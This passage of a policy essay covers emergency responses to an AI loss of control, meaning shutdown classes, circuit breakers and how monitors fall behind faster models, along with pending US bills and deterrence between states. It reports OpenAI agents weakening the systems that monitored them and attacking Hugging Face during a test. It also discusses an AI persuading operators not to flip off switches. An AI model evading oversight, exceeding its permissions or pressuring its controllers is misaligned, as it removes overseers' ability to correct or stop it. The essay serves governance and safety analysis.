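Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect a loss of control to emerge gradually, which gives executives and officials time to agree on a response between levels. But a climb from level 1 to level 5 that would take three years at the old pace of AI progress would take four months at nine times that pace, and a committee that met twice a year might miss all of it. The people who would have to authorise action may also not understand the warnings. Two crisis simulations run by IST revealed a wide gap in understanding of what a loss of control could mean.

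### Very costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher considers a system already operating outside anyone's control. He distinguishes cases in which people could regain control only with extreme losses from cases in which they could not regain it at all. An emergency plan is useful only in the first kind of case. For the second, he wants governments to change conditions beforehand so that people would still have some way to regain control. For example, robots could stop working unless hardware that people control renewed their authorisation, and power stations could keep a physical off switch that no software can override.

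Gruetzemacher argues that people needn't outsmart a superintelligence if their defences depend on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. This is a good answer to the claim that resistance would be hopeless. But people would still operate the switches, and an AI system might persuade them not to. He aims to leave a hostile system with only uncertain methods such as persuasion.

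For the costly cases, he sorts responses into three classes:

- **Class 0** stays within a single data centre, and the developer can usually manage it without help.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down whole regions of cloud computing, cutting network connections or disabling robots.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure, including electricity, across wide areas. It requires authorisation from the highest political level.

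Everything OpenAI did in September was Class 0. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too large for one data centre would probably spread beyond two or three, so the people in charge might have to go straight from a company's own decision to a national emergency.

The right response also depends on whether the system is hostile. For accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that nobody has to authorise at the time, like those that halt stock trading during a crash. Against a hostile system, he recommends deliberate steps, each approved at a higher level than the last, that stay in force until people have verified that the danger is over.

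It may be hard to tell which kind of incident is under way. When OpenAI's agents weakened the systems monitoring them, the company could not say whether this was more than excessive persistence. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification, although the most drastic measures depend on both. Class 2 requires extremely high confidence, which he accepts people may be unable to reach quickly.

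### Shutting down infrastructure

Vermeer's 2025 analysis for RAND, which Gruetzemacher summarises, considers measures for stopping an AI system that has spread around the world. They include using other AI systems against it, shutting down the internet and disabling electronics on a large scale. Vermeer thought a complete global shutdown of networks would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the system but probably wouldn't stop it from spreading.

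Shutting down networks or power to stop an AI system would do enormous harm to society. Shops, ports and drug makers rely on digital systems, so a network shutdown lasting days could leave whole countries short of food and medicine. A power cut on the same scale would also stop water supplies and life-support equipment. Gruetzemacher expects that Class 2 measures would affect billions of people.

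Suppose a shutdown would kill ten million people but would certainly prevent a takeover that would otherwise kill all eight billion. Counting only deaths, a shutdown would be justified once the chance of a takeover passed one in 800. But leaders who acted at that threshold would order about 800 shutdowns for each takeover they prevented, and would kill as many people as they saved. They would need a much more reliable warning to do much good, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to get one.

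Gruetzemacher suggests preparing food reserves, spare power equipment and secure supplies of medicine so that a shutdown would do less harm. Leaders would then be more willing to order one, and a hostile system that expected this might be deterred. The reserves would also be useful in other disasters. He notes, however, that no government has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. His framework also includes little on how countries would coordinate, although he admits that no country could contain a widely spread system alone without violating others' sovereignty.

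### How capable is too capable?

Each of these plans stops working once the system's abilities exceed those of the people and tools opposing it by a certain margin, which differs from plan to plan. The times below are rough estimates based on the steps involved.

| Plan | Who must act | Time it needs | Fails once the system can |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt system | Monitoring software or OpenAI staff | Minutes to hours | Run outside OpenAI's data centres, or misbehave in ways the monitors don't recognise |
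| Somani and colleagues' preparedness measures | Developers, then governments | Days to weeks | Control significant resources before anyone notices |
| IST's warning levels | Executives and officials | Months to years | Improve faster than officials can respond to each level |
| Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers | Nobody, once they are installed | Seconds to minutes | Work against them deliberately |
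| Class 1 measures | Governments | Hours to days | Run on equipment the authorities can't identify or reach |
| Class 2 measures | National leaders | Days, mostly for verification | Do without the infrastructure, or keep people from shutting it down |

Faster progress can widen the gap between a system and its monitor, even if every system is well monitored. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months and uses each one to monitor the next. The monitor is then three months of progress behind the system it watches. If progress becomes nine times faster, the monitor is behind by what used to be 27 months of progress, or nine months if the developer finishes a model every month.

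OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so that its defences improve along with its models. This helps only if the defending models are nearly as capable as the ones they watch. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control even of a system that shared human goals, if its abilities went far beyond what people could understand.

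### Which effects can people reverse?

Restoring data is the easiest kind of reversal, but it requires a clean copy and knowledge of when the tampering began. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. If an agent had been quietly altering a hospital's records for that long, a hospital that kept backups for only 30 days would have no clean copy. One that kept them for a year could restore the records from the day before the tampering began, but it would lose 54 days of genuine entries. At a thousand entries a day, staff would have to check 54,000 entries to recover the genuine ones. Trustworthy AI could do much of the checking, so a takeoff might make this kind of recovery faster.

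Developers can also go back to an earlier model. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, even though its training had already been penalising the behaviour correctly. Abandoning a model does not remove the code it wrote for other projects. A company whose AI writes most of its code would have to find and review everything the faulty model had worked on.

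Whole computer networks can be rebuilt quickly. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped out much of the network of the shipping company Maersk, whose staff reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. They were lucky that a single copy of a crucial directory survived, in an office in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. Physical equipment takes longer to replace. Large power transformers, for example, often take more than a year to build and deliver.

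After a loss of control, people would also have to disable the system before reconnecting anything, or they would lose control again. Gruetzemacher thinks the surest method is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had been close to existential. The shutdown does more harm the longer people take to make sure the system is disabled. He adds that even a quick recovery would be poor if it left power concentrated in a few hands.

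Some effects other than deaths are also permanent. Victims of a data leak can change their passwords and bank cards but not their medical histories. A website can take down instructions for making a weapon, or a published AI model, but people who have already saved copies will still have them. Governments would then have to defend against anyone who might use those copies. They could do that quickly if the threat were a software flaw that a patch can fix, but much more slowly if it were a disease that needs a new vaccine.

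Trust can return, but it takes time. Doctors who learn that an AI system altered their records may keep checking every dose by hand long after engineers have repaired the database, which leaves them less time for patients.

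## Which rules would have to be in force before a takeoff began?

Most remedies depend on access to a developer's records, the power to shut down a system, or something else that governments would struggle to arrange during a takeoff. Chan and colleagues, who include Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close".

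### Reports, limits and emergency plans

Chan and colleagues' first priority is for developers to report standard figures on research automation to governments and outside auditors. To judge how likely an explosion is, officials would need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess a similar figure from a press report, and their answer on whether limited compute would prevent a takeoff may depend on that guess. To notice the start of an explosion, officials would need to know how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms are getting more efficient. Anthropic showed METR some of this information but redacted much of it. A regulator could act on such figures without publishing them, which would meet Anthropic's objection that publication would help its competitors.

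A software explosion would begin with the AI systems that companies use for their own research. Existing reporting laws mostly concern incidents, and Chan and colleagues found that these laws either don't adequately cover those systems or don't specify what to measure.

They also suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants. An auditor on site could preserve evidence as events unfolded. Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack about six weeks afterwards, when they could no longer run the main model behind it.

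The second priority is to be able to limit the pace of AI progress. A government could let a company continue only if the company properly monitored its automated research, or could cap how much capabilities may rise within a given period. It could also work out with data-centre operators how to pause particular research jobs. Chan and colleagues leave the thresholds to policymakers.

The third is to prepare for the consequences, with emergency plans for a loss of control, a collapse in employment or an international crisis. Chan and colleagues also want citizens to have timely access to AI systems that can help them detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. Without it, a family suing a developer might face lawyers with far better tools than its own.

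### The voluntary slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023 because, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thought the models of that time were too weak to carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. By 2026, AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve safety.

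Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Amodei also wanted companies to agree on common safety standards and supported some form of government cooperation, but he was not asking for a halt.

Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators the same access within hours. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right" without committing to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work (The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). President Trump refused most clearly, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

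The companies had agreed to let people monitor their work, but had not agreed on how fast to develop AI. Competition law may be one obstacle, because rivals who jointly hold back a product risk being treated as a cartel. The Business Times noted that nobody knew whether antitrust enforcers would allow coordinated pacing. Congress could remove that doubt with an exemption, but companies would need it before a takeoff, while they still had time to negotiate.

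Amodei asked for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

The wait would set a minimum generation time, which in Ord's analysis largely determines how fast a takeoff can eventually get. If training took a month and the wait lasted 60 days, four rounds would fit into a year. With three months of training and a 90-day wait, only two would fit, and each would have to bring eighteen months' worth of ordinary progress for the takeoff to be fast. The rule would make a fast takeoff harder, but not impossible. The company could also keep using its previous model for research during the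 wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objected that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. The only federal bill the company had promoted was its own draft, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It would let officials ask a judge to stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. During a takeoff, by the time officials could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it.

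### Pretraining loss as a speed gauge

OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Such a limit needs a measure, and OpenAI has proposed pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of 25%, the loss is about 1.39, and at 50% it falls to about 0.69.

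Developers already track how well a model predicts text while it trains, so they could stop a run when this measure reached an agreed value. An auditor could calculate it too, using a secret text, since a model that had already seen the text would score higher than its ability justified.

The measure's main weakness is that it ignores everything developers do after pretraining. The speed-up Epoch AI found from 2024 coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models. A company could have kept its pretraining loss constant and still made much of that progress. A limit on loss would therefore need to be combined with tests of the finished system, including any tools it uses.

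### What Washington could already do

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new leading models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The reviews began in early August, but their terms remained unclear a month later (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

The government had already shown that it could compel AI companies as well as make requests of them. On 12 June, Anthropic halted access to its two most advanced models because of US export controls, which restrict the transfer of American technology to foreign countries and people. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

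The episode shows that officials can quickly take a leading model off the market without a new law. But export controls are a poor way to stop a takeoff, because they govern who receives a technology. A company whose American staff use an unreleased model to build the next one need not export anything.

In September the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, joined Trump in signing a White House accord. Each promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and none of the four promises limits the pace of research. The White House later gave developers until 31 December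 to hire their auditors.

### The three bills

By early December members of Congress had proposed three major bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, turning the administration's improvised practice into a licensing system. But a takeoff could run for months on unreleased models, so a rule that applied only at release could come too late.

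Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff used them and before release. The regulator could also require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

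The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts read this as strict liability, it would help a victim's family after the power-grid disaster. It might not help if terrorists had directed the agent, because the agent would then have done what its user intended. If the developer went bankrupt, victims would still need compulsory insurance or a state scheme. Enacting the rule before a takeoff would let developers know it in advance, which is why Weil wanted a statute.

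The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but the bill's biggest problem is that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, AI would make three years' worth of progress in the meantime.

Congress is also unlikely to act that quickly. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. States may move faster, and California could regulate much of frontier AI development by itself because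 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could take effect sooner. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days, and the department could then order companies to slow or shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it would probably not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

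### If a takeoff came in 2027

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Use in a 2027 takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and EU rules | In force, or due by 1 January 2027 | Officials would receive incident reports |
| Federal reviews before release | Voluntary | Officials could test a model if its developer agreed |
| White House accord | Signed, not enforceable | Outside auditors might notice trouble |
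| Export controls | Used in June 2026 | Officials could cut off access to a released model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | If passed soon, officials could halt some released systems |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Pending | Officials could block dangerous models, if Congress passed either bill and the regulator was ready |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | If passed, emergency halts only; most other powers would start in mid-2028 or later |

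No U.S. law now in force would let officials limit how fast a company's AI improves its successors. Illinois will require annual independent audits, but not until 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new requirements.

### Rivals abroad and deterrence between states

The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival country would not. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when he signed the accord, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Amodei also rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A six-week delay by the leaders would cut that lead by about a third, and a year's delay could eliminate it. Followers learn partly from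 the leaders, so they might slow down too, but nobody knows by how much.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempted it. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals might begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and bomb the buildings as a last resort. To keep a crisis from escalating, governments would explain beforehand what would provoke them and build data centres away from cities.

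This needs no treaty and could restrain a developer that no foreign court can reach. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, it requires a state to recognise a rival's attempt in time to stop it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A software explosion might need no new buildings, and from outside it could look like ordinary work in a data centre. A government might act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war if it misread a routine training run. Sabotage may also only delay a project that keeps copies of its models elsewhere.

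Better information would help with the first difficulty. Chan and colleagues want countries to share reports of incidents and early warning signs, to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and to clarify in advance whether and how they would deter one another. But without a way to verify the reports, each government would have to decide whether to believe its rival's.

### Expertise, delay and abuse of power

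Regulators may not know enough to use the powers they receive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for federal approval restrains companies only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to assess each new model. Anthropic alone finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If all of the roughly five leading developers did the same, the agency would have about one model a week to assess, and more during a takeoff. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, think nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval could officially endorse risky work. Their objection is much weaker against a limit on pace, which doesn't require officials to predict what a particular model will do.

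A slowdown would also delay the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean six million more deaths. Counting only deaths, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than about one in 1,300. Whether it did would depend on how developers used the year, and if they merely waited, the risk might not fall at all.

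Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule giving officials power over the pace of AI development could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. The administration that restricted Anthropic's models in June had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but outsiders have little way to check. A court hearing soon after an emergency order would let the affected company contest it, and publishing the reasons for the order would let everyone else judge whether officials were treating competitors alike.

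Finally, a government could set up all this for an intelligence explosion that never comes. Naam and Lambert have good reasons to doubt that one is close. Their doubts are a weaker objection to a limit on pace than they seem, because a limit affects companies only if progress is fast. If a law allowed at most three years' worth of progress in any one year, for example, no company would ever reach the limit if the sceptics were right. But the public would still pay for the inspectors, and officials would still hold a power they could misuse.
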